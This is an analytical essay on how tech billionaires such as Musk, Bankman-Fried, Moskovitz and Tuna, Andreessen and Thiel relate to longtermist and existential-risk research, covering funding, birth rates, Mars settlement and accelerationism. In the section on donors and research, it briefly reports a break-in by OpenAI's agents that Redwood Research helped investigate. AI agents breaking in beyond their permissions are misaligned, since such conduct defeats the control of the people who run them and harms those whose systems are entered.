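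Musk may care about the future for a different reason, though. Effective altruists want to maximise happiness, according to an article in The Conversation, while Daily Times reports that Musk defines his own philosophy as "questioning reality and the meaning of life". A small, unhappy population could preserve consciousness and might answer some deep questions, but it would not maximise happiness. A few remarks don't settle what Musk thinks about welfare, but they don't commit him to the philosophers' view of it.

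Bostrom's paper also gives Musk less support than the retweet suggests. A 2025 essay in Deccan Herald discusses Musk's vision alongside Bostrom's calculation of the lives lost to delay, but Bostrom goes on to rank safety far above speed. Someone who accepted the whole paper would be in no hurry, and would want good evidence that another AI company, such as Musk's xAI, would make extinction less likely before starting it.

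The Intercept (2022) suggested that longtermism appeals to Musk because anyone who helps to get humans off Earth receives a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for everything else they do. Greaves and MacAskill don't excuse people in this way, and their proviso about net harm in the near future is hard to reconcile with Musk's part in ending foreign aid programmes. Alexander Berger, CEO of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of effective altruism, told the journalist Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the US aid agency had room for improvement but that some "real amazing work" there was "catastrophically cut". The Intercept could still be right about Musk's psychology, because people can misuse a theory to excuse what they do.

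Effective altruists disagree about whether Musk is one of them. In an online discussion of why outsiders see longtermists as power-seeking, one called Musk and Thiel "longtermism adjacent" and doubted that they were proper longtermists. Another replied that both men have organised their lives around influencing the long-term future, and that any reasonable test that excluded them would exclude almost everyone else too. That reply is fair for the modest version of longtermism, but the strong version requires people to compare their options, and someone can devote a career to the future without doing so.

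MacAskill had been in touch with Musk before the endorsement. A newspaper profile of MacAskill, archived on News Sniffer, quotes a March 2022 message in which he told Musk that Bankman-Fried had "for a while been potentially interested" in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill said he very much did, and described Bankman-Fried as very dedicated to making the long-term future go well.

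New Statesman (2022) found it unsurprising that some of the world's most powerful people were seizing on MacAskill's ideas, which in its view have little to offer anyone else. MacAskill's messages with Musk show that he sought out such people himself, but not that Musk had adopted his philosophy. Musk's first question was whether Bankman-Fried had huge amounts of money.

### Bankman-Fried and the double-or-nothing game

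Bankman-Fried came much closer to the philosophers' view. He was a student when MacAskill met him and encouraged him to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and said he would give away nearly all of his fortune. In 2022 his Future Fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised, committed about $160 million to work on AI safety, pandemics and other longtermist causes.

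Bankman-Fried also accepted part of the reasoning that many longtermists find troubling. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. The whole expected gain comes from a roughly one-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and in every other case nobody is left. Greaves and MacAskill worry that a similar willingness to bet on tiny chances of huge gains might undermine their argument, but Bankman-Fried was apparently happy to act on it.

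FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

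Shortly after the collapse, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in direct messages whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Futurism quotes him as replying "Yeah." He added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot", and complained of a "dumb game we woke Westerners play" in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them. He also disowned his statement to Piper a few months earlier that people should not do unethical things for the greater good.

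These answers suggest different explanations of the fraud. If his ethics were a pretense, effective altruism gave him a good reputation but no motive. If he never believed that some acts are wrong even when done for a good end, he may have deceived people partly because he wanted to do good. Each answer is weak evidence by itself. He was facing ruin and probably prosecution, he later said he had been talking about what companies do to look good, and the trial judge found that he had repeatedly committed perjury.

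Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave better evidence that the ideas contributed. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, rejected attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds, and thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility.

His ethics also gave him an unusual reason to gamble. A second billion dollars adds far less to one person's comfort than the first, but it may do almost as much good as the first for a donor who wants to prevent many catastrophes, so he can justify bets that a selfish person would refuse. His giving also seems to have been partly sincere. By one account, Alameda in its early days donated much or all of its yearly profits while it was borrowing at 50% interest and in danger of going broke, which would be a very strange choice if he only wanted a good reputation.

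However, many people commit fraud without being motivated by moral philosophy. The appeals court wrote that Bankman-Fried treated FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. He may have seen the political contributions as altruism, but the real estate is harder to explain that way. After the collapse, one effective altruist wrote that no plausible ethics lets someone lose money trading and then bet other people's money to win it back, and that the same basic behavior had ruined banks before. MacAskill's book had already warned readers against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Even a utilitarian who followed no fixed moral rules should have counted the customers' losses and the damage to every cause that relied on FTX's money.

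The case that longtermist ideas contributed to Bankman-Fried's fraud seems stronger than his defenders in the movement allowed, but it applies to only one part of those ideas. Concern for the far future gave him a use for almost unlimited money, and his indifference to risk gave him a reason to gamble for it. Neither justified taking it from customers, and to do that he had to ignore the moral constraints that Greaves and MacAskill include in their theory. Those constraints don't follow from the size of the future, so a reader convinced only by the arithmetic can easily leave them out. Most people who accept similar arithmetic have not defrauded anyone, which suggests that fraud takes a good deal more than accepting the arithmetic.

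MacAskill responded within days that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He admitted that Bankman-Fried had gained goodwill from ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and wrote: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Time magazine later reported that people who had worked at Alameda warned MacAskill and other leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. They complained of dishonesty and recklessness, not theft from customers, so the warnings don't show that anyone knew of the fraud, but they make it hard to defend MacAskill's assurance to Musk in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* reported in August 2026 that the movement was still reckoning with the collapse, even as it stood to receive tens of billions of dollars from fortunes made at AI companies.

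### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away far more than Bankman-Fried did. They co-founded Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. By Smith's account, it has distributed $7 billion, most of it from their fortune. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the total for 2025 at more than $1 billion, of which other donors provided over $200 million.

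Coefficient Giving is rapidly increasing its spending on AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity funding rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

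But the couple also fund a great deal of global health work. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had now promised $4.5 billion over three years to programmes that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. At least $2 billion of the money is for malaria.

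Strong longtermists would not divide their money this way. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate puts AI safety so far ahead of bednets that a donor who believed anything like it would need a very good reason to commit about $1 billion to each cause in the same year. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its AI work more than money does, so perhaps it can't spend the malaria money well on AI right now. But it expects to keep expanding, and a strong longtermist could save the money until it had hired more people. Moskovitz and Tuna behave more like donors who take several moral views seriously instead of letting one calculation decide everything.

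Tuna's explanation fits this. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), she says that for most of her time as a donor she cared most about global health. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety but didn't fully share their sense of urgency. She changed her mind because evidence of AI progress accumulated and she trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument. Berger's account of why the organisation took up the subject sounds more like the philosophers' reasoning. He told Smith that about ten years ago AI risk looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which justified paying attention. That is expected-value reasoning, though it doesn't require counting digital people in other galaxies.

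Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, but its stock market listing in November 2026 did not make him happy. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which he says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI is moving too fast, and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares, now worth billions, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. His spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check what it does with the money.

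Some critics think the malaria money serves another purpose. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse" whose leaders and funders want to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. But $4.5 billion is a very large sum to spend for that purpose, and Good Ventures' other decisions don't fit the theory well either. In 2024 it declined to fund research on whether digital minds could have moral standing, which anyone planning a civilisation of uploaded people would surely want to understand. Gleiberman may be right that some effective altruists valued global health partly for the respectability it brought, but the theory does little to explain Moskovitz and Tuna's giving.

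### Tallinn and Buterin

Tallinn has probably worked more closely with existential-risk researchers than any of these other donors. He helped to found two of their organisations, and he says his grants totalled about $51 million in 2024. Like Musk, he signed a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He said that year that he had met nobody at the companies who put the risk of a new model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. The New Republic names him with Thiel and Musk in its account of the Silicon Valley following for Bostrom's concept of existential risk. Tallinn clearly uses the concept, but people can fear extinction without any theory about future generations, so his worry doesn't tell us how much weight he gives to people who don't yet exist.

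Buterin made his largest gift during the cryptocurrency boom of 2021. He gave the Future of Life Institute a huge quantity of a joke cryptocurrency that someone had sent him unasked, and the institute raised about $665 million from it. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he says he thinks most technology is good and slowing it down is harmful, but he treats AI as an exception because it could cause human extinction. He therefore wants people to build defensive technologies faster, an approach he calls "d/acc", and hopes that people can eventually connect their brains to computers to keep pace with AI.

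That last hope makes Buterin more of a transhumanist than Moskovitz or Tuna appears to be. His policy is close to what Bostrom recommended long before him. But Buterin could support it for the sake of people alive today, so their agreement about policy is weak evidence that they agree about ethics.

### Do the donors shape the research?

Donors influence which subjects researchers study. When Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would drop several areas of work, worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, it said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The staff had been interested in funding research on digital minds, but the donors refused. At least one researcher whose organisation had relied on the money for work on insects and wild animals reported that other projects there no longer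 had secure funding. Moskovitz publicly acknowledged that his choices might have an unintended chilling effect. Good Ventures became open again to funding research on digital minds in October 2025.

Coefficient Giving does more to influence the field than choose among applications. It tells strong grantees to think bigger, and considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, its largest AI safety grant so far. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the one who investigated it. This speeds up decisions, but it also means that a few people's judgement can have a large effect.

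It is much harder to establish whether donors change what researchers conclude. Funders and grantees often agree, but that could be because the researchers persuaded the funders. Tuna's account suggests that influence ran in this direction, at least at first. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs behind the organization's AI grants, summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Open Philanthropy deserves credit for examining these beliefs, but a team it employs is not the ideal judge of whether its money has been wasted.

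The 2024 decision offers a way to test whether the money affects how much work gets done. Someone could count the papers and new researchers on digital minds before Good Ventures withdrew, during the gap, and after October 2025, and see whether they fell and recovered compared with a similar subject that kept its funding. To test whether the money also affects conclusions, someone could compare grantees' risk estimates, ideally from before and after they received funding, with those of researchers who have secure university jobs and no such grants. It would also help to know whether grantees who publish unwelcome results are less likely to have their grants renewed. Without such evidence, the fears Cremer reported show that some senior scholars expected retaliation, which is itself a problem, but not that it happened.

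Researchers' dependence on AI companies' success may soon become a bigger problem than any donor's philosophy. Smith cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation does. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents and had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

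Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are already heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen to the AI safety field if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A researcher who persuaded governments to halt the AI race could help cause such a fall and so lose her funding. That gives her an incentive to prefer milder proposals, even if her donors sincerely want AI development to slow down.

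Tighter conflict-of-interest rules would not settle who should choose what researchers study. In July 2026 the political theorist Rob Reich debated Berger on the subject at an event described in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which also raised the question of what such fortunes mean for democracy. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument behind them but wouldn't win a majority of votes or attract a market. This is a good reason to let donors pay for research on a danger that governments are ignoring, but a weaker reason to let one couple's limited time and energy determine whether anyone studies digital minds.

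## Do researchers share the billionaires' aims for births and Mars?

Musk wants people to have more children and wants a city on Mars, and he defends both aims as ways to preserve civilisation. Existential-risk researchers also worry that civilisation could end, but people who fear the same disaster can disagree about how to prevent it, so this shared worry doesn't show that his projects put longtermism into practice. Kirschey and Hauer (2026), in *Tech billionaires and power*, report scientists' doubts about settling Mars and then turn to critics who warn about the ideologies of Musk, Thiel and other technology elites.

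### How many children?

Musk is the best-known advocate of pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, usually for the sake of society or the species. He wrote on Twitter in 2022 that low birth rates were a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, and Fortune (2024) described him as constantly brooding over them. In August 2026, commenting on Singapore's efforts to support families, he wrote that there will be no more humanity if we stop having children, according to Govorit Moskva's *Маск предупредил об угрозе исчезновения человечества из-за снижения рождаемости*.

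That is true if births stop entirely, but a population with a low birth rate shrinks slowly. A stable population needs about 2.1 children per woman. If the world average were 1.6, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before. Ten billion people would become roughly 660 million after ten generations, or 300 years, and it would take about 1,500 years to get down to 10,000. This change would be enormous and perhaps very bad, but people would have centuries to respond.

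The organised pronatalist movement is small and mixed. Malcolm and Simone Collins, a couple who used to work in venture capital, run the campaign group Pronatalist.org, and the Natal Conference first met in Austin in 2023. The conference draws technologists, religious conservatives and people who worry mainly about their own nation's population, and none of them needs a view about AI or posthumans to attend. Tallinn, an existential-risk donor, reportedly gave the Collinses' foundation nearly half a million dollars in 2022. That links the movement to existential-risk funding, but the sum is only about 1% of what he says he granted in 2024 alone.

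Some longtermists worry about shrinking populations. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that progress depends on how many people do research, and that each discovery tends to take more effort than the last. If the population falls, progress could stall. He fears that humanity would then live for a long time with weapons such as engineered pathogens but without the defences that later technology might provide. He considers having children one way to do good, but he doesn't want to scold people who have none, and he opposes restricting contraception or abortion.

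The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso devote *After the Spike* (2025) to population. They expect the world's population to peak within decades and then fall for generations. They think this would be a loss, partly because fewer people would make discoveries that benefit everyone else and partly because good lives are worth living. They reject coercion, defend reproductive freedom and admit that no one knows how to raise birth rates permanently.

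They have also made an explicitly longtermist argument. Their paper "With a Whimper" argues that a small population would be more vulnerable to extinction from a threat that a larger one could survive, according to the abstract quoted in The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk’s concerns over declining fertility*. A disease that spared one person in a million would leave 8,000 survivors today but only 660 in a world of 660 million. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to care about birth rates even if the decline itself would never kill anyone.

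Musk's money probably reached their research group. His foundation gave the University of Texas at Austin $10 million in 2021, and NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details* reported that the gift was for the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative, which Spears directs. But according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV drew on, which the blog Joe.My.God. reposted in part, the foundation told the tax authorities only that the money would "support research programs". Bloomberg's reporters connected the gift to the initiative by interviewing more than a dozen demographers.

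The gift is a good reason to check the group's work, but Spears and Geruso have not simply adopted their donor's politics. Bloomberg also reported that Musk had endorsed taking the vote away from childless people, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to choose that Spears and Geruso defend in their book.

Organisations that work on existential risk pay little attention to birth rates. Neither Coefficient Giving nor 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, makes birth rates a leading priority. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety in August 2026 averaged about $11 million a day, more than Musk gave to Texas in total. Money for population research may be listed under headings such as economic growth, so a proper count would require checking every grant, but only a large amount would change this conclusion.

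Their forecasts help to explain the neglect. If AI systems can do most research within a few decades, progress will no longer depend on how many scientists are born, and MacAskill mentions AI as a possible way out of stagnation. This reasoning is awkward for Musk, who sells shares on the promise that AGI is near. He can't easily argue both that AI will soon do nearly all the work and that civilisation will fail for lack of workers, though he may want more humans for their own sake.

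### Whose children?

Critics accuse Bostrom of worrying about *who* has children, citing a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures in his *Existential Risks* (2002). He suggests that advanced civilisation may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places. He writes that if this continued for a very long time, we might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species", which is where critics tend to stop quoting.

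Bostrom then gives reasons not to worry much. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although he says it was unclear whether this reflected real gains in intelligence. He expected genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. He also argues that natural evolution is so slow that other developments would almost certainly make the question irrelevant first. He classes the scenario as a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never reaches a posthuman level, and considers crunches much less likely than sudden disasters.

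These qualifications show that falling intelligence is not one of Bostrom's main fears. But critics can still object that he assumes it would be a threat if less intelligent people had more children, and that one of his reassurances is that parents will be able to select better genes. So the passage supports the claim that an early text of the field contains a eugenic concern. It doesn't support Musk's campaign for more births, because the species Bostrom imagines has plenty of children.

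The investors and the researchers come closest on embryo selection. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation. A company then reads their DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate, for example, each embryo's risk of heart disease. The parents then decide which embryo to implant. Altman invested in Genomic Prediction, an early company in this business, and in Conception, which is trying to make human eggs from other cells. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, backed Nucleus Genomics, which offers similar predictions.

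In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points at most, and considered how widespread selection might affect a society's supply of scientists. MacAskill, in his chapter on stagnation, mentions cloning outstanding scientists or engineering people to be better at research as ways to make up for a smaller population. All three are discussing what might happen, not appealing for funds, but Torres has a fair point here, because they treat changing people's genes as a possible means to a better future.

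Embryo selection isn't a form of pronatalism, because a couple who choose among ten embryos still have one child. An investor in it might hope to spare families a disease, to breed cleverer people or to make money from a growing market, and we can't tell which from the investment alone.

### Would Mars protect anyone?

In *Elon Musk shares vision of Mars as 'life insurance' for humanity*, Carnahan (2025) reports that Musk calls Mars "life insurance for life collectively". Musk pointed out that the expanding Sun will eventually destroy all life on Earth, which is true but not a reason to hurry. His more urgent argument is that a nuclear war, a meteor or a technological decline could leave people on Earth unable to send ships. According to Firstpost, he therefore considers consciousness secure only when a Mars settlement could keep growing after supply ships stopped coming. The first outposts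 would not protect anyone by that standard.

In *The Precipice*, Ord agrees that spreading out would help against dangers that strike each planet independently. If Earth and Mars each had an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing both would be 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if every disaster that destroyed one planet also destroyed the other, the chance would still be 10%. Ord thinks the risks from war, disease and tyranny would be somewhat correlated between planets, and the risk from unaligned AGI would be almost completely correlated.

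He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. This includes about one in ten from unaligned AI, about one in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about one in 10,000 from all natural causes together. If a finished settlement on Mars removed all the natural, nuclear and environmental risk but no other risk, it would lower his total by about 0.3 percentage points. It would also help against some pandemics, such as one that began with a laboratory accident. His numbers are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Mars to be the best protection available.

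In July 2026 a critic suggested that Musk had overlooked dangers that could travel from Earth to Mars, and Musk replied that he had always known about them. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* describes Musk's view that distance would still help, because the journey takes about six months and good launch opportunities come only every 26 months. This is a sensible point about disease, since an infected crew would probably fall ill on the way.

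Settling Mars would be poor protection against a misaligned AI. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that defends settlement as a way to reduce extinction risk, accepts that such an AI or a dangerous ideology could spread as information at the speed of light. A radio signal reaches Mars in less than half an hour. Any settlement that exchanges software with Earth would have to treat every message as a possible attack.

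The post replies to Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The "time of perils" is the present period of danger, which Ord expects to end, and settling space is one possible reason it might. Thorstad doubts that settling Mars could cut the risk a thousandfold or more, and asks whether people able to design a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth would be unable to send it to another planet.

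People who want a refuge from catastrophe could build it on Earth instead of Mars. A 2019 essay on the Rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, considers both sealed habitats on Earth and space colonies as places where a few thousand people might survive. A bunker can't survive everything that destroys the planet, but builders can reach it by lorry, and the air outside is breathable for most of the time before the disaster. A writer on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog judged that spending a few billion dollars to reduce existential risk would be rational, but left open whether Mars was the best use of the money.

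### Could settling space make things worse?

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large space settlements would add new threats. He says space technology has already made nuclear war more dangerous, because the long-range missiles that carry warheads are space vehicles. A society able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Colonies that grew apart from Earth, politically and perhaps biologically, would have reasons to fight and no common government to stop them. Life in a sealed habitat might favour tyranny, because whoever runs the air supply has power over everyone. Deudney would give up ambitious settlement for the foreseeable future and use space for arms control and for looking after the Earth.

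The argument about asteroids requires much less guesswork than the one about colonies, which depends on guesses about politics centuries from now. Ord himself makes the asteroid argument when he discusses whether to develop ways of deflecting asteroids.

Bostrom's 2002 paper warns of a race to colonise the universe in which the winners are those who use everything they have to send out more probes, consuming resources that could have supported something worthwhile. The race might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so the only workable protection might be never to start it. Bostrom wants humanity to settle space, but he clearly thinks some ways of doing so would be unacceptable.

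### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX has adopted the researchers' vocabulary. In its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that life on a single planet exposes humanity to existential threats. It promises "species-level redundancy" and says it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. It also hopes to help civilisation harness the full energy output of the Sun.

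Fortune (2026) reported that Musk will receive a block of shares, potentially worth $600 billion or more, only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. That suggests he is serious about the colony, more than a published company goal would. The award also gives him a financial interest in the project, which Ord does not have.

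SpaceX, however, is putting most of its investment into AI. In the first quarter of 2026, it made about $10.1 billion of capital investments, of which $7.7 billion went to AI and $1.1 billion to the division that builds its rockets. That division spent another $930 million on developing Starship, the rocket meant for Mars. The company promotes Mars as protection against existential risk, but Ord considers AI the largest source of that risk, and it is the risk against which Mars would help least.

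In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, because that would be a faster way to secure civilisation's future, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. He had suggested in 2016 that a Mars landing could happen by 2018, later moved the date to 2022, and in 2025 aimed to launch five uncrewed ships in 2026. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported that by December 2026 he hoped for an uncrewed landing on Mars in five or six years.

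The change weakens his argument, because the Moon is only a few days away and offers little of the isolation that he says would protect Mars. SpaceX's prospectus describes a lunar base as a way to greatly expand AI computing and as a stepping stone to Mars.

### A hope and a priority

Several leading researchers want a large future in space. The largest numbers in Bostrom's calculations, and in Greaves and MacAskill's, depend on such a future. Ord calls becoming a multiplanetary species an inspirational project that may be necessary for humanity to achieve its potential. Critics are right at least that these philosophers and Musk share a picture of the distant future.

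Critics are wrong if they infer that the philosophers want to spend money on settling space now. Ord would leave the decision to his Long Reflection, a period of deliberation after humanity has made itself safe. Greaves and MacAskill did not include rockets among the causes they compared with bednets. In 2022, 80,000 Hours published a profile of space governance, the work of agreeing on rules before countries and companies start claiming territory. The group ranked this work below its top priorities, which were led by AI.

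Chris, in *Security Among The Stars*, comes closer to Musk's view than most researchers do. He argues on a forum for effective altruists that space settlement, done right, could make humanity much safer at a manageable cost. But he expects curiosity, pride, profit and national rivalry to drive settlement whatever researchers say, so he wants researchers to influence how it happens.

The two sides differ most clearly on timing. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a delay of a century matters very little compared with even a small cut in extinction risk, so it hardly matters whether the first city on Mars appears in this century or the next, unless the city itself makes extinction less likely. Musk thinks it would, and fears that the chance to build it may not last. That fear is reasonable and close to MacAskill's worry about stagnation. But Musk said in February 2026 that a city on Mars might take more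 than 20 years. For a researcher who expects the greatest danger to come from AI before then, the city would arrive too late, and it would offer little protection against AI even if it were ready.

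## Are accelerationist investors and the researchers they attack one movement?

Musk at least claims to share existential-risk researchers' fears. Other investors consider those fears dangerous. Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and David Sacks have accused people who warn about AI of causing deaths, preparing the way for a world dictatorship and lobbying for one company. The US government joined in these attacks in September 2026. Yet Gebru and Torres group Andreessen and Thiel with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the people under attack.

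### Andreessen's manifesto

In his Twitter profile, Andreessen called himself a TESCREAList, a "cyberpunk activist" and, according to Truthdig, an AI accelerationist. It is hard to know how seriously he meant "TESCREAList", since people often adopt a hostile label as a joke.

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and compete, and that a machine people build, own and control has no such drive. He also complained that believers in AI risk could not say what evidence would prove them wrong.

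He went further that October in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die whom AI could have saved if its development had not been prevented. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and describes a six-decade campaign against technology that has gone by many names. His list of those names begins with "existential risk" and also includes sustainability, the precautionary principle and tech ethics.

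Andreessen's argument that slowing AI is a form of murder counts only the deaths that delay would cause. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would cause 30 million. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion). Andreessen can reply that the risk is too small to cut by that much, but his argument would then depend on that estimate of the risk, which calling delay murder does not support.

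Parts of the manifesto fit the TESCREAL account well. Andreessen wants to fulfil Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", lists Kurzweil among his "patron saints", and hopes for 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. Most of the others on that list have little to do with the TESCREAL ideologies, and many are free-market economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that building technology for profit is a kind of philanthropy.

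That conclusion casts doubt on one common explanation of why rich technologists like effective altruism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. It may have done so for Bankman-Fried. But the manifesto would better serve a billionaire who wanted to justify keeping his money, because effective altruists would ask him to give it away.

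### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen's saints include two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants AI and other technologies developed as fast as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism. Four anonymous Twitter users described it in a newsletter in May 2022, and the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Andreessen endorsed the movement by adding "e/acc" to his profile. *P(doom)*, a student newspaper article (Mathur, 2026), credits him with launching it alongside Verdon, but the movement was already a year old when he endorsed it.

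Verdon and his co-founders draw on the physicist Jeremy England to argue that life arose because living things are good at using up energy and so increasing entropy, roughly the disorder of the universe. Because a growing civilisation uses more energy, they want humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can harness the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. They think AGI is the way to do this.

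This is a weak foundation for ethics. Even if the universe tends towards entropy, it doesn't follow that anyone should try to increase entropy, and a forest fire increases it too.

Their case against effective altruists doesn't depend on the physics, though. They generally think the risk of extinction from AGI is negligible. They also argue that if the risk were real, many competing AIs in a free market would handle it better than a government could, because central control would create a single point of failure and a temptation to tyranny. Verdon has also objected to maximising happiness because one could do it by drugging everybody.

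The founders differ from many transhumanists too. In their 2022 statement of principles, they said they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence. Verdon has suggested that natural selection could lead AI to replace people as the dominant species, and he doesn't seem to regard this as a catastrophe. Andreessen, who is also called an accelerationist, says this outcome is impossible and writes about machines that serve people.

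### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel used to fund the people he now attacks. His foundation gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's institute, originally called the Singularity Institute, and he spoke at its conferences. In a January 2023 talk at the Oxford Union, he complained that a group which once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence had turned against technology. That November, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, he warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in AI risk.

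In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. The Guardian published extracts from recordings, in which Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. He said today's Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, whereas an earlier age might have imagined a mad scientist. According to one listener's published notes, he counted Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because they favour a world government that would restrain science.

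The charge against Yudkowsky is half right. He does want governments to enforce a worldwide halt to large training runs, and an authority able to do that would be very powerful. But he doesn't want to stop all science. In the Time article calling for the halt, he suggested a possible exception for AI systems that work only on biology.

Thiel's view of Bostrom probably comes from a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". In it Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention allowed a small group to destroy civilisation, and argues that preventing this might take extremely effective policing and global governance. He doesn't claim that such an invention is coming, and he warns that the same powers could make a tyranny permanent. Thiel can reasonably find the paper alarming, but it is an odd basis for calling Bostrom an enemy of science. A few months after the lectures, Bostrom published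 the paper in which he advises AI developers to be "swift to harbor".

Thiel's reasons for changing sides matter more here than the theology. Unlike Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk, Thiel has said that he takes the dangers of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI seriously, but he thinks that a world state formed to prevent them is at least as dangerous and gets much less attention.

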